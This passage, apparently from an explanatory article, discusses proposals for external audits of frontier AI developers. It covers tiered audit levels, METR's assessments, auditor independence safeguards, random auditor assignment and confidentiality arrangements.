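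| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and they count METR's 2025 review among the first such audits. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations, much as outsiders repeat public benchmarks, and can catch a developer that publishes only its favourable results. METR's autumn assessment resembles level 2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data.

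Even at level 2, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. The recommended audits would therefore help catch honest errors and selective reporting, but would be unlikely to expose a company determined to falsify its reports. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so an audit of the best-behaved model would be unrepresentative. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware and who decides whether a model is safe to release.

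### Who chooses the reviewer, and what the reviewer may see

Outside review of AI developers is mostly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that reviewers usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Reviewers depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some developers do not name the reviewers they used.

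METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but, according to Bot Mutiny, it did accept free tokens (use of the company's models), mostly for analysing data. METR's website lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other companies that have given it access and tokens. Working without a fee removes one of the ways in which Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants, but a developer can still decline to invite a critical reviewer back. METR's findings in May and November suggest that this risk has not stopped it from reporting problems. They are weak evidence about other reviewers and no evidence about developers that don't give outside reviewers access.

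Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the result, but they do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They propose several further safeguards:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit.
- Staff who move between a developer and an auditor should have to wait before working on that developer's audits.
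- From level 3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company should pay.
- A separate body should inspect the auditors' work and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for reviews. But the safeguards would restrict those organisations, and similar rules already apply to financial auditors.

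Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would go further by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. This would be harder to arrange for AI, where few people have the necessary skills and an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Repeat checks look easier to copy, since a second evaluator could redo a random fifth of the first one's tests. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, so a regulator would do well to run a small trial first.

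Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A leak could expose a model's weights or training methods, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry information from one to another. Privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Companies preparing to merge face similar problems. They often let a "clean team" read confidential documents in an isolated room and keep its members out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on devices that the developer monitors.

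These arrangements reduce the risk of a leak, but a developer could still use confidentiality as an excuse to hide an unfavourable record. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over whether the justification was adequate. A developer with something to hide could then no longer reduce the chance of detection in the inequality to zero without penalty by refusing to open its records.
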